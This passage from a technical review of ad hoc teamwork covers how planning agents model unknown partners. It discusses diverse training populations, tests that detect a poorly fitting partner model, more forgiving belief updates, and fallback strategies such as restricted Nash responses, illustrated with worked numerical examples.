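A type that learns avoids some of these problems. It could start by treating every yielding probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that after k yields in n encounters it predicts (k + 1) / (n + 2). If the partner yields in 35 of the first 50 encounters, this type's total log loss is 1.8 nats higher than the true policy's, compared with 4.1 for the fixed catch-all and 7.7 for the 0.9 type. The learning type then predicts 0.69, so the planner correctly waits when the crash penalty is 5 and goes when it is 1.5. However, the type has to learn about each situation separately, and an episode of the driving task is too short for that.

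### Populations built for diversity

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a simple way to generate a population. It trains several agents by self-play from different random seeds and keeps copies from different stages of training, so the population includes both clumsy and skilled partners. Different seeds may also lead to different conventions, but the method doesn't ensure this. Villin and colleagues created variety by changing how much each partner valued the other players' rewards and how heavily losses counted. They trained the groups separately so that each could develop its own habits.

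Other methods search for diversity directly. BRDiv (best-response diversity) aims to produce a set of teammates that need different responses. It trains each teammate to do well with its own intended partner and badly with the partners intended for other teammates.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines what such a search should find. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner policy. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner policy without a best response. For a single meeting at the intersection, the policies "go" and "wait" are enough, although there are infinitely many kinds of driver.

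One of their test games shows why the earlier objective can miss part of this set. Two agents each walk to one of four corners, A, B, C or D. They earn 10 for meeting at A or B, 8 for meeting at C or D, and 6 if one goes to A or B and the other to C or D. They earn nothing if one goes to A and the other to B, or if one goes to C and the other to D. The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner.

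Suppose a method scores a set of four teammates by adding up their returns with their intended partners and subtracting α times the returns of all mismatched pairs. A set with one teammate for each corner scores 36 − 48α, and a set with two teammates for A and two for B scores 40 − 40α. The second score is higher for every α ≥ 0, so no fixed weight makes this method rank the set covering all four corners above the other.

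The alternative, called L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weight with constraints. Let R(j, i) be the return when response policy j plays with teammate i. L-BRDiv maximises the sum of R(i, i) over all i, on the condition that for every pair of different i and j

R(j, i) + τ ≤ R(i, i) and R(i, j) + τ ≤ R(i, i)

where τ is a small positive number. Each teammate must do better with its own response than with any other, and each response must do better with its own teammate. Two teammates for corner A break this rule because each does equally well with the other's response. One teammate for each corner satisfies it, because both 8 and 10 are more than 6. During training, the method raises the penalty for a constraint while the policies violate it and lowers the penalty once they satisfy it with room to spare.

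Rahman and colleagues trained agents on the generated sets and tested them with hand-written teammates, six in a matrix game and fifteen in each corner game. In three of the four games, agents trained with L-BRDiv's teammates earned significantly more than agents trained with teammates from two earlier methods. In the fourth, where agents at mismatched corners earn nothing, BRDiv did slightly better. In a foraging game whose minimum coverage set has six members, L-BRDiv found four or five of them.

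A planner may need more than one teammate per best response, as in the earlier example of drivers who yield with probabilities 0.99 and 0.8. Its prior would then have to include several types of partner for each response, so that at least one type with the right response also fits the partner's behaviour.

*ROTATE* continually generates teammates that maximise the current agent's regret, instead of fixing a set in advance. Alone, this objective rewards sabotage, because a teammate can raise the regret by ruining the game whenever its partner departs from the best response. In a five-step game that either player could end early for a penalty of 1, teammates trained this way were almost certain to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible positions. *ROTATE* therefore also rewards teammates for leaving positions from which some partner could still do well, and its teammates almost never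 ended the game. Saboteurs would be harmful in a planner's prior too, because the planner would take precautions against partners it is unlikely to meet.

ROTATE's agents had the highest average return in five of six tasks when tested with 9 to 13 held-out teammates per task. In the later *JaxAHT* benchmark, no method was best in all five tasks. ROTATE, fictitious co-play and a diversity method called CoMeDi were the strongest, and each came first at least once. The benchmark controlled the amount of training, tried up to 140 settings for most methods and chose among them with a separate group of teammates. Fictitious co-play's results are surprising, since its limitations motivated many of the later methods. More elaborate objectives may therefore add less than earlier comparisons suggested. The methods that generate a population first and train the agent afterwards did notably worse on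 a larger foraging grid than on a smaller one.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) also point out in *ConventionPlay* that many populations consist only of partners that each follow one fixed convention. An agent trained with them learns to defer to its partner even if the partner could switch to a better convention. *ConventionPlay* groups fixed partners by how well they play together, then trains adaptive partners that can each follow only some of the conventions. An agent trained with both kinds has to find out which conventions its partner can follow. This agent outperformed agents from existing methods when the test partners could follow several conventions.

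A planner will try to move its partner to a better convention only if its prior includes partners who might follow. Suppose it meets one partner ten times. Matching on one convention pays 1 per meeting, matching on another pays 0.5, and mismatches pay nothing. The partner starts with the poorer convention. A planner whose prior contains only fixed conventions will go along with it and earn 5. If the planner instead plays the better convention in the first two meetings, and switches back if the partner hasn't changed, it earns 9 in total with a partner who copies the planner's previous choice and 4 with one who never changes. Trying the better convention is worthwhile if the probability that the partner copies is above 0.2, but a prior of only fixed conventions sets that probability to zero.

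### Types with adjustable parameters

If a list's cautious driver slows with probability 0.9, the list doesn't include a driver who slows with probability 0.85. A cautious type with an adjustable probability would cover both. Albrecht and Stone tested types with adjustable parameters in a foraging game. Each type had three parameters: the agent's skill level, how far it could see and the width of its field of view. Two of the four types were leaders, which independently choose an item to collect, and two were followers, which try to work out where another agent is going. Listing every combination of ten values per parameter would turn the four types into 4,000.

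Their planner instead keeps a single estimate of the parameters for each type. Each time the partner acts, the planner revises the estimates for one or more types, then updates the probabilities of the types by Bayes' rule as if the estimates were correct. It chooses its own action by Monte Carlo tree search. Revising one type per step worked about as well as revising all four and took about a quarter of the time.

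On a 10 × 10 grid with one partner, a planner with the correct parameters for the partner's type collected every item in 98 per cent of games. With random parameters that it never revised, it did so in 71 per cent. On a 15 × 15 grid with two partners, the figures were 79 and 41 per cent. In many of the failures, the wrong parameters trapped the planner in an endless loop. Estimating the parameters during play recovered much of the loss. The estimation method that completed the most games came close to the results with correct parameters when given more computation, but even its basic version took about a second per update, compared with 0.05 seconds for a faster Bayesian method.

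Even with estimation, the planner often misidentified its partner. On the smaller grid, its final probability for the true type averaged 0.98 with correct parameters and 0.31 with random ones. A blind guess among the four types would give 0.25. The method with the best completion rates raised the 0.31 to 0.48, or to 0.57 with more computation. By the end of a game, every method still gave some type an average probability of at least 0.9.

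This is the most direct evidence that a more flexible list helps a planner, because a type with random parameters is in effect a wrong policy. However, the partner always belonged to one of the four listed types, so the experiment did not include a partner that chose items in a different way. The planner could also see the whole grid.

Continuous parameters also weaken the guarantees for known partners. If the prior spreads its probability over every value between 0 and 1, no single value has positive weight, so the ln(1/w) bound does not apply. Albrecht and Stone show that absolute continuity also fails, even for a partner who chooses between two actions with a fixed probability. This may matter little in practice. The learning type described above has the same kind of prior, and its extra log loss keeps growing, but very slowly. If the partner yields in 700 of 1,000 encounters, the extra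 loss is only 3.3 nats.

### What the partner is able to do

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a set of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick up objects in the kitchen. It uses capabilities because they carry over from one task to the next, while a partner's habits may not. If the partner lacks a capability, any action that requires it has no effect.

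After each task, their planner samples 500 combinations of capabilities and computes a joint plan for each. It keeps the combinations whose plans resemble what happened and estimates the probability of each capability from how often it appears among them. With twenty capabilities there are about a million combinations, but the planner stores only twenty probabilities and can reuse them in the next task.

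In a simulated tidying task with twenty capabilities, the planner's estimates of its partner's capabilities were almost entirely correct after five tasks. At first, about 75 per cent of the actions needed correction because the planner's choices conflicted with the partner's plan. This fell below 30 per cent for a highly capable partner and below 5 per cent for a less capable one. In a cooking game with ten capabilities, the planner still had about a fifth of them wrong after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer actions that the partner couldn't perform, but the rate of corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. There are many good ways to prepare a meal, and knowing a partner's capabilities rules out some of them but doesn't determine which of the others the partner will choose.

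Tisnikar and colleagues also recorded 225 cooking games by 15 people and estimated the players' capabilities afterwards. Their original method got 46 to 75 per cent of the capabilities wrong, because people often did not follow the one plan it computed. A version that compared each game with a varied set of plans reduced this to 27 to 39 per cent. In two of the three conditions, however, the players seem to have lacked only three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that they could do everything would have got about 30 per cent wrong, compared with 29 and 27 per cent for the improved method.

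### From finite-state controllers to programs

The walker who alternates between left and right needs to remember only which side comes next. A finite-state controller describes behaviour like this with a few internal states. Each state has an action, and a rule gives the next state after each observation. The alternating walker needs two states, as does tit for tat.

With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2ⁿn²ⁿ deterministic controllers with n states and a fixed starting state. That makes 64 with two states and about a million with four. A prior can still cover every size, for example by giving all the controllers with n states a total probability of 1/2ⁿ, divided equally among them. Statisticians call such a prior nonparametric because it sets no limit on the number of states. Each two-state controller then has a prior weight of 1/256, and each four-state controller has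 about one in 17 million. By the ln(1/w) bound, the planner's total expected prediction error is at most 5.5 nats for a two-state controller and 16.6 nats for a four-state one.

A planner does not have enough compute to update millions of candidate policies separately, so it has to search for the plausible ones. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz built a planner around finite-state models of the other agent. Schwartz and colleagues mention this planner among earlier methods that use Monte Carlo tree search. The POSGGym study did not include it, so there is no comparison with POTMMCP on the same unknown partners.

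Programs can describe even more kinds of behaviour. In Solomonoff's theory of induction, each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so the length of the shortest program that reproduces the partner bounds the planner's total expected error. For a program of 200 bits, about 25 characters of text, the bound is 139 nats. A planner that guessed uniformly among five actions for fifty steps would have a total log loss of only 80 nats, so the bound is of no practical use within one episode.

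Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, narrow the search with a language model. Their system, ROTE, gives the model a record of someone's behaviour and has it write short Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε, divides ε among the other actions and weights the programs by Bayes' rule.

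Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten hand-written agents in a grid world and on robot assistants in a household simulator. Its predictions were up to 50 per cent more accurate than those of competing methods, including networks trained to imitate the recorded actions. In a separate study, ROTE predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. These experiments measured the accuracy of the predictions, but not the return of a planner that acts on them.

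The programs could serve as types in POTMMCP, because they turn a history into action probabilities. But ROTE infers them from records of what the agent observed and did, and a planner cannot see those records directly in a partially observable game. The language model also writes the programs after seeing the behaviour, so they are likely to fit it even if they are wrong. A planner would do better to weight new programs by how well they predict actions taken after they were written.

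### Policies learned from people

If the partners will be people, records of human play are an obvious source of types. *JaxAHT* includes policies for the cooking game that imitate recorded human players. For Level-Based Foraging, its developers collected 1,299 games from 180 people and combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train a policy that plays well and still plays like a person. This work shows how to build such types, but the library uses them only to test trained agents, so it doesn't show whether a planner benefits from having them in its prior.

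How the designer groups the records can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose half the people always keep left and the other half always keep right. A single policy that imitates them all without using memory will choose each side half the time. With this policy as its only type, a planner that meets the same person ten times never learns which side to choose, and scores 5 out of 10 on average. If the designer makes each group a separate type, the planner averages 9.5.

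Imitation also provides little information about situations that people did not reach. This is a particular problem for tree search, which must predict the partner's response to every action it tries, including unusual ones. If nobody in the records made a certain aggressive move, the imitated partner's response to it is arbitrary, and the planner might overvalue the move.

### What a large set costs

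Combining several of these sources would produce a long list of policies, with few particles for each. At the POSGGym study's rate of 116 particles per second, a planner with one second per move and 100 equally likely types has about a 31 per cent chance of starting with no particles for the partner's true type. At 20 seconds per move, the risk is negligible. More partners make the problem much worse, because three partners with 100 possible types each give a million combinations.

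A new policy also needs its own entries in POTMMCP's payoff table. At 1,000 episodes per pairing, adding one policy to a list of 100 takes roughly 100,000 episodes. Schwartz and colleagues point out that many episodes can run at once, so this is practical for fast neural networks, but policies that perform their own search would take much longer.

A longer list of types also slows identification, by an amount that depends on how similar the types are. Suppose the partner yields with probability 0.9, every other type on the list yields with probability 0.2, and the planner sees whether the partner yields even when the planner itself doesn't go. The planner then needs about four observations on average before it goes if there are four other types, and about six if there are 99.

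The delay is much longer if the other types yield with probability 0.82, just below the 0.833 at which going becomes the better choice. With four of them and equal priors, the planner predicts a yield probability of 0.836 and goes immediately. With 99, it predicts 0.821 and waits for about 120 encounters on average, forgoing 0.4 each time. The extra types together outweigh the true one, even though each differs little from it.

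A designer can check whether the prior needs a policy by removing it and simulating the planner with a partner who follows it. If the return barely falls, another policy already covers that partner well enough. The designer should also simulate the planner with partners who follow the remaining policies, since the removal can change how quickly it recognises them.

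## How can a planner notice a bad fit and limit its losses?

Some partners will follow none of the listed policies, however long the list is, and the planner cannot detect this from the posterior. The posterior probabilities always add up to one, so a badly fitting policy gets a high probability whenever the others fit even worse.

In the earlier example, the partner yields with probability 0.7, and the planner's two types yield with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. If the partner yields in 35 of the first 50 encounters and the priors are equal, the posterior is 0.82 for the 0.9 type and 0.18 for the 0.4 type. But a partner of the 0.9 type would yield 35 times or fewer in only about 7 of 100,000 runs of 50 encounters, and a partner of the 0.4 type would yield 35 times or more in about 2 of 100,000. A planner that compared each type's predictions with the observed count, instead of with the other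 type's predictions, would reject both types.

Such a test needs little data when the error is large. After 25 encounters, a one-sided test at the 1 per cent level would reject the 0.9 type about two-thirds of the time. But counting actions works only if a type's action probabilities stay the same at every step, and most types react to the situation and to what has happened so far.

### Testing types whose predictions change

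To illustrate the difficulty, Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner with three possible actions and a hypothesis that assigns them different probabilities at each of five steps. The hypothesis assigned probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the actions the partner took. None of these is zero, so no single action refutes the hypothesis.

A planner can score the whole sequence by dividing the predicted probability of the partner's action at each step by the probability of the most likely action, then averaging the results. The score here is 0.47. A partner who followed the hypothesis would score 0.81 on average, and would score 0.47 or lower only about three times in a thousand. With five steps and three actions, the planner can calculate that probability by listing all 243 possible sequences, but with a hundred steps and twenty actions there are far too many to list.

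Albrecht and colleagues therefore use sampling. After each step, the planner draws an action from the hypothesis and adds it to a reference sequence. If a^τ is the partner's first τ actions, â^τ the first τ actions of the reference sequence and z the score, the test statistic after t steps is

T = (1/t) Σ_τ [z(a^τ) − z(â^τ)]

To find out which values of T are typical, the planner draws N more sequences from the hypothesis in the same way and calculates T for each as if it were the partner's. It then fits a skew-normal distribution f to these values, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the distribution of T is often lopsided early on. The planner divides the curve's height at the partner's T by its height at the peak, and rejects the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01.

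That ratio only approximates an ordinary p-value. For a normal distribution, it falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the mean, where the two tails together hold 0.24 per cent of the probability. At any one step, the test is therefore less likely to reject than its 1 per cent threshold suggests.

The hypothesis can be a single type or the planner's whole belief, because a posterior-weighted mixture of types also gives one probability for each action. Testing the mixture is usually more useful, since the planner acts on it. For example, a planner might model two types of walker, one that keeps left and one that keeps right, each slipping with probability 0.01. If it meets the walker who alternates between left and right, it gives the walker's actual choice a probability of only 0.02 at every second meeting. Two such surprises in four meetings are already strong evidence against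 the mixture.

### What the test guarantees and how well it works

Albrecht and colleagues show that when the hypothesis is correct, T need not settle on a fixed value, but argue that its fluctuations eventually follow a normal distribution. The skew-normal family includes the normal distribution, so the fitted curve can have the right shape in the long run. Their proof treats the score differences at successive steps as independent, but they are correlated because the algorithm builds each sequence by extending the previous one. This matters little in practice, because the planner fits the curve to sampled values. However, there is no guarantee that the test will reject a wrong hypothesis.

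Whether it does depends on the scores, and Albrecht and colleagues used three. The first is the ratio above. The second measures the difference between the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns to the partner's action and to a typical action. The third compares how often the partner took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it.

In the first experiments, each partner followed a sequence of randomly generated action probabilities, regardless of what the planner did. The experiments simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis about the partner and half with a wrong one. For most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision at nearly every step, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 actions. The third score failed when used alone, because random probabilities average out and all such partners end up looking the same. Drawing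 50 comparison sequences worked up to 10 percentage points better than drawing 10, but drawing 100 was barely better than drawing 50. An update took less than 10 milliseconds, even when it included fitting the curve.

These figures are weak evidence about short episodes. A test that never rejected anything in the first fifty of 10,000 steps could still be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Albrecht and colleagues also report the share of steps with a correct decision, not how often a planner with the right hypothesis would get at least one false alarm. A planner that tests at every step should therefore wait for repeated rejections before it discards its types.

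The test was less accurate with partners who reacted to the planner, in the same 78 games that Albrecht and colleagues used to compare priors. It still rarely rejected a correct hypothesis, but it often failed to reject a wrong one because the planner's actions had not revealed the difference. When the planner acted at random, which exposed more of the partner's behaviour, accuracy rose considerably, especially for partners controlled by decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low for partners controlled by neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

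Deliberate probing would help, but it can reduce the planner's payoff. In the earlier example of the driver who yields more often when the planner goes, a waiting planner could discover its mistake only by going, and by its own estimate each attempt would lose 3.2. Albrecht and Stone add that a probe may change the partner's behaviour in ways the planner did not intend. They consider safe exploration of this kind an open problem.

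Adding a catch-all type to the prior can also make a bad fit harder to detect. A type that gives every action the same probability gets the highest possible value on the first two scores whatever the partner does. If that type is a walker who chooses left or right by coin toss and the real partner alternates between them, the third score can't detect the mismatch either, because the partner still goes each way half the time.

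The test can also reject a type whose error is harmless. If the planner's type yields with probability 0.9 and the partner with probability 0.85, an ordinary test at the 1 per cent level has an even chance of rejecting the type after about 240 encounters. Yet with a crash penalty of 5, going is the right choice in both cases. Albrecht and Stone suggest that correctness may be too strict a standard, and that a planner should check whether its model is adequate for the task. They also note that a rejection doesn't show why the model is wrong or how to repair it.

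All of this assumes that the planner sees the partner's actions. In the POSGGym environments it usually doesn't, but it could instead test its predictions of its own observations. POTMMCP already simulates steps to refill its belief, and the share of them that match the real observation estimates how probable that observation was. A low share alone doesn't show a bad fit, because every observation is improbable when many are possible. The planner would have to compare the share with those it gets for observations drawn from its own belief. Even then, an unusually low share could come from a wrong belief about the state as easily as from a wrong belief about the partner.

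### Slower and more forgiving updates

A planner can also protect itself by drawing weaker conclusions from what it sees. One method, tempering, raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

Pr(πₘ | h) ∝ ρ(πₘ) L(h | πₘ)^η

With η = 0.1, each observation moves the log odds a tenth as far. For the partner who yields with probability 0.7, the share of planners that choose to go after fifty encounters falls from 45 per cent to about 2 per cent. Tempering only delays this mistake, because the odds still drift towards the 0.9 type, and it delays correct conclusions too. If the partner is of the 0.9 type, an ordinary planner goes after three or four encounters on average, and a tempered one after about 34. The tempered planner loses 0.4 for each extra encounter it waits, or about 12 in total. Tempering also can't restore a type with a likelihood of zero, because zero to any positive power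 is still zero.

Forgetting, or discounting old evidence, helps a planner adapt when its partner changes. Suppose the planner multiplies its log odds by 0.8 before adding each new observation. In the earlier example, an aggressive driver turned cautious after ten sightings, and the standard update needed fourteen more to switch its estimate. With forgetting, it needs four. The drawback is that short chance runs of misleading observations can repeatedly switch the estimate for a partner who never changes, because older evidence no longer carries enough weight to prevent it.

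Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, combined forgetting with the sum posterior:

L(h | πₘ) = Σ_τ f(t − τ) πₘ(x_τ | h_τ), with f(ξ) = max[0, 10 − 0.05(ξ − 1)³]

The weight f is 10 for the partner's latest action, 3.75 for the sixth most recent and zero for older ones, so only the last six actions count. HBA used this update against 427 visitors to a science exhibition in London, who played twenty rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors. It had only five hand-written types for the first game and six for the second. Its average payoff matched that of two algorithms that learn how often the opponent takes each action, and it did better on other measures, such as the players' combined payoff and the share of matches won. This is encouraging because hardly any visitor can have followed one of the types exactly.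 But the experiment did not test HBA with an ordinary posterior, so it is unclear how much discounting older actions helped.

### PLASTIC's bounded-loss update

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, wanted to keep one wrong prediction from eliminating a generally good model. After the partner takes action x, PLASTIC multiplies each model's weight by

1 − η[1 − πₘ(x | h)]

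and rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant η is at most 0.5. At that value, a model that gave the partner's action a probability of zero loses half its weight, where Bayes' rule would take all of it. The driver A60, who refuted both listed drivers in turn, would simply halve the weight of each, and the planner's belief would remain defined.

Barrett and colleagues expected this to work better than Bayes' rule for partners outside the set, and report that informal tests supported them. They also state that the weights converge to the true model if it is in the set. That is right for partners who never randomise, but the running example shows that it can fail for those who do. Give the planner a type that yields with probability 0.7, which is the truth, and one that yields with probability 0.9. At η = 0.5, each yield multiplies their weights by 0.85 and 0.95, and each failure to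 yield by 0.65 and 0.55. The average change in the log odds of the 0.9 type over the true type is

0.7 ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.3 ln(0.55/0.65) = 0.028

This is positive, so the weight moves to the wrong type, whereas Bayes' rule would find the true one. The update scores each model in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, so a model can gain by exaggerating how likely the most common action is. With only the original types of 0.9 and 0.4, the log odds move towards the 0.9 type by 0.10 per encounter, compared with 0.03 under Bayes' rule, so the planner starts making its high-loss mistake after about 18 encounters instead of 62. The bounded loss therefore protects against sudden elimination, but not against overconfidence. A designer could get the same protection by mixing a little noise into every type and keeping Bayes' rule.

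PLASTIC nevertheless did well with new partners in the pursuit game with four predators. As in the 2011 tests, the planner needed only four hand-written types to outperform the students' own programs on the 20 × 20 grid, with 13.36 captures in 500 steps compared with 9.97. A planner that knew its teammates' true program did better still. Barrett and colleagues then replaced the hand-written types with decision trees, each trained on 50,000 steps of one earlier team. With trees for 28 other teams, the planner did only slightly worse than one that also had a tree for its current team. The planner again did far better than the students' own programs when the partners came from a separate group of student-written teams.

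These experiments changed the models but kept the same update, so they provide evidence that a varied set of learned types can cover new partners, but little evidence about the bounded loss. A second series of tests used simulated robot soccer, but all seven teams were already in the known set.

### Adding a policy during play

If no listed policy fits, the planner can try to learn one that does. A simple way is to include a type that is a learning algorithm. Barrett, Stone and Kraus did this in 2011 with a decision tree trained during the episode. The planner can then use its other types for the first few steps and switch to the learned one if it predicts the partner better.

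An episode rarely holds enough data to learn a policy from scratch. If a driver yields with a probability of about 0.7, a planner needs roughly 80 observations to estimate that probability to within 0.1. If the driver behaves differently in ten situations, the planner needs roughly 80 observations of each, but an episode of the driving task lasts at most fifty steps.

Barrett and colleagues reduced this requirement with transfer learning, which reuses data about earlier partners. Their algorithm first measures how much the data from each past team helps to predict the new one. It then adds the data sets one at a time, starting with the most useful, and chooses a weight for each. The planner had watched 28 past teams for 50,000 steps each and the current team for 100. Adding the model learned from this data to the 28 old ones significantly improved the planner's results. Even ten steps of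 watching the current team gave a useful model. Increasing this number from 100 to 1,000 helped significantly, but the gains from 10 to 100 and from 1,000 to 10,000 were not significant.

Ten steps would fit into most episodes. However, PLASTIC did this learning before play began and kept the models fixed afterwards, so the experiment didn't test a planner that has to act while it collects the data. The planner could also see every agent's position. Albrecht and Stone describe learning another agent's policy under partial observability as an open problem, with little work outside games like poker.

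A planner can also judge its policies by their returns instead of by predictions, which requires no model of the partner, but this was slow in the soccer experiments. In the version with two attackers, an algorithm that chose among seven ready-made policies by their past scores needed about 1,750 games to do as well as one policy trained for all the teams together. PLASTIC, which identified its teammate's team from how the teammate moved, ranked the right team first 90 per cent of the time after five games. Learning from returns is slower because they are noisy and arrive only once per game, whereas every movement gives evidence about the partner.

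### Trusting predictions only as far as they have worked

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Their planner chooses among several ready-made policies of its own, called experts. For each one it has an average past payoff Ū and a payoff U* that its types predict for the future, and it ranks the experts by

(1 − C) Ū + C U*

The weight C is the planner's confidence in its types. It is the average, over all past steps, of the ratio used in the statistical test, which is the predicted probability of the partner's action divided by that of the most likely action.

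The experiments covered the 78 games, with five experts, five types and 5,000 rounds per game. When the partner's true type was on the list, adding the predictions improved the expert algorithms by up to 15 per cent, though plain HBA did better. When the true type was missing, C usually fell quickly, and the combined planner did about as well as the expert algorithm alone and much better than HBA. This behaviour suits a planner that can't know in advance whether its partner's type is on the list.

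However, the comparison with HBA overstates the fallback's advantage. HBA often acted at random because its posterior had become undefined, which a little noise in the types would have prevented. Like the test, the confidence measure scores vague types too highly. With the partner who yields with probability 0.7, C approaches 0.73 if the planner's only type yields with probability 0.9, and 1 if its only type yields with probability 0.5. The planner also had 5,000 rounds to learn which experts perform well, far more than it would have in a single short encounter.

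### Hedging against an opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a planner can fall back on a Nash equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it the value of the game whatever the opponent does. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains that the planner then gives up whatever it could have gained from the opponent's weaknesses. A best response to a model of the opponent collects that gain, but may lose heavily if the model is wrong. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst case falls below the value of the game.

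The restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, lies between the two. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the best reply to the planner's strategy. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as a pair of strategies σ₁ and σ₂ such that σ₂ is a best response to σ₁, and σ₁ is a best response to the mixture

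p σ_fix + (1 − p) σ₂

where σ_fix is the model. One can compute the pair by solving a larger game that begins with a hidden lottery. With probability p, the planner plays a copy of the game in which the opponent is a machine running the model. Otherwise it plays a copy with a free opponent, and it never learns which copy it is in.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the trade-off. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the planner models its opponent as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

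| Planner's strategy | Return if the model is right | Worst-case return | Restricted Nash response when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | p is below 2/3 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 | p is between 2/3 and 8/9 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | p is above 8/9 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain and a third of the exposure. It is also better than a simple blend of the other two strategies. Playing paper with probability 1/3 and the equilibrium otherwise would have the same worst case, −0.33, but would gain only 0.08 from the modelled opponent. The restricted response does better because it includes some rock, which beats the scissors that a free opponent would use against paper.

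Suppose the model is wrong, and the opponent plays scissors half the time instead of rock. On average, always playing paper loses 0.25 per round, the middle strategy loses 0.08 and the equilibrium loses nothing.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that a restricted Nash response is equivalently the best response to the model among all strategies whose worst case is at most ε below the value of the game. Each p corresponds to some ε, and a designer may find it easier to decide how much loss to accept than how far to trust the model.

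*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) reports that Johanson and colleagues found that, in poker, values of p such as 0.95 or 0.99 kept most of the gain and greatly reduced the worst-case loss. In the small example, both values would give the full best response and no protection, so p has to be chosen for each game. The 2016 paper also notes that a slightly wrong model does little damage even when the planner plays a full best response. The larger danger is an opponent who plays badly at first to mislead the planner, then exploits its response.

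A fixed p does not change as the planner gathers evidence about its opponent. The planner in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* instead updates its model after every hand and adjusts the restriction to its confidence in that model. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu and colleagues, 2022) trains two kinds of policy in advance. One responds to the planner's current estimate of the opponent, and the other is fixed and conservative. During play, an algorithm that learns from the results chooses between them. Albrecht and Stone describe a related method from Wang and colleagues, who start from the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions and respond to the worst model within a chosen distance of those frequencies.

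Computation is the main obstacle in large games, because the planner has to solve for both an equilibrium and a best response. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) makes this practical by looking only a limited number of moves ahead at each decision. As in the small example, its restricted response did significantly better than a blend of the equilibrium and the best response. The pursuit game in the POSGGym study is zero-sum, so the approach could apply there, but the study did not test it.

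### Why cooperation is harder

Cooperative games often have no useful safe strategy. Suppose a planner and its partner must carry a table through a door together. If the partner refuses to help, the planner's return is 0 whatever it does. All of its strategies therefore have the same worst case, so it can't choose between them by picking the safest.

The pursuit game with four predators is like this. The team has to block all four squares around the prey, so an agent that plays it safe is certain to fail. Barrett and colleagues considered two simple baselines for their agent, standing still and moving at random, but left both out because the team never caught the prey with either. In soccer, the team almost never scored with either baseline.

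A safe strategy is more valuable when the planner can achieve something alone. Suppose a joint task yields a reward of 1 if the partner helps and 0 if not, while working alone always yields 0.6. A planner that loses confidence in its model can work alone and give up at most 0.4. If working alone yields only 0.05, doing so is barely better than failing. In Level-Based Foraging an agent can collect some of the food without help, whereas in Cooperative-Reaching it scores nothing unless its partner arrives at the same goal.

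*Safe Equilibrium* extends the restricted response to games that are not zero-sum and to games with more than two players. It assumes that each of the other players follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response to the rest. In a cooperative game, this assumption is optimistic rather than cautious, because a partner who plays a best response helps the planner. If the planner keeps left, the imagined partner keeps left too. The method offers no protection from a partner with a fixed convention of its own, which is the main danger.

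Cooperation therefore needs a different kind of fallback, a policy that does reasonably well with most partners who are trying to succeed. In Cooperative-Reaching, a planner could switch to the policy H8 after an alarm, since H8 does well with all eleven tested partners. Such a policy is not guaranteed to do well with other partners, and in some games it may not exist.

### Falling back on the search policy

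The obvious fallback for a planner like the Combined method is the trained network it already uses as its search policy. Search gradually weakens the network's influence, so the planner could search for less time, penalize departures from the network's policy, or stop searching when a test rejects its types.

The POSGGym results partly test the first option. With unknown partners, the network alone usually did better than the Combined method, so less search would have helped. But a planner that always limited its search would lose the Combined method's advantage with known partners. Solinas and colleagues tested the penalty only on single-agent problems.

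Stopping when a test indicates a bad fit could in principle keep both advantages. It would also fit the theory, because the convergence theorem of Schwartz and colleagues assumes a partner from the known set, and a bad fit is evidence against that assumption. No published experiment appears to have tested this approach with POTMMCP or the Combined method.

Detecting a bad fit may bring only a small gain. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that searching earns 0.05 more than the network alone with known partners and 0.02 less with unknown ones, and that half the partners are known. A planner that always searches then earns 0.015 more than the network on average. A perfect alarm that stopped the search from the first move with every unknown partner would raise this to 0.025. If the alarm took half the episode to go off, roughly half of the extra 0.01 would be lost, and false alarms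 with known partners would reduce it further. In this example, one false alarm loses as much as two and a half correct ones gain, so the alarm would have to be fast and reliable.

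## Do agents without explicit beliefs cope better?

If a trained network makes a good fallback for a planner, a designer might use the network alone. With unknown partners, RL-BR usually equalled or beat the POSGGym planners, although it had trained with the same policies that were in the planners' priors.

### Why the network might have an advantage

Schwartz and colleagues suggest two reasons. A neural network can generalise, so what it learned with one driver may carry over to a similar one. RL-BR also doesn't use particles to approximate a belief, so it avoids the errors caused by having too few. They did not test either explanation.

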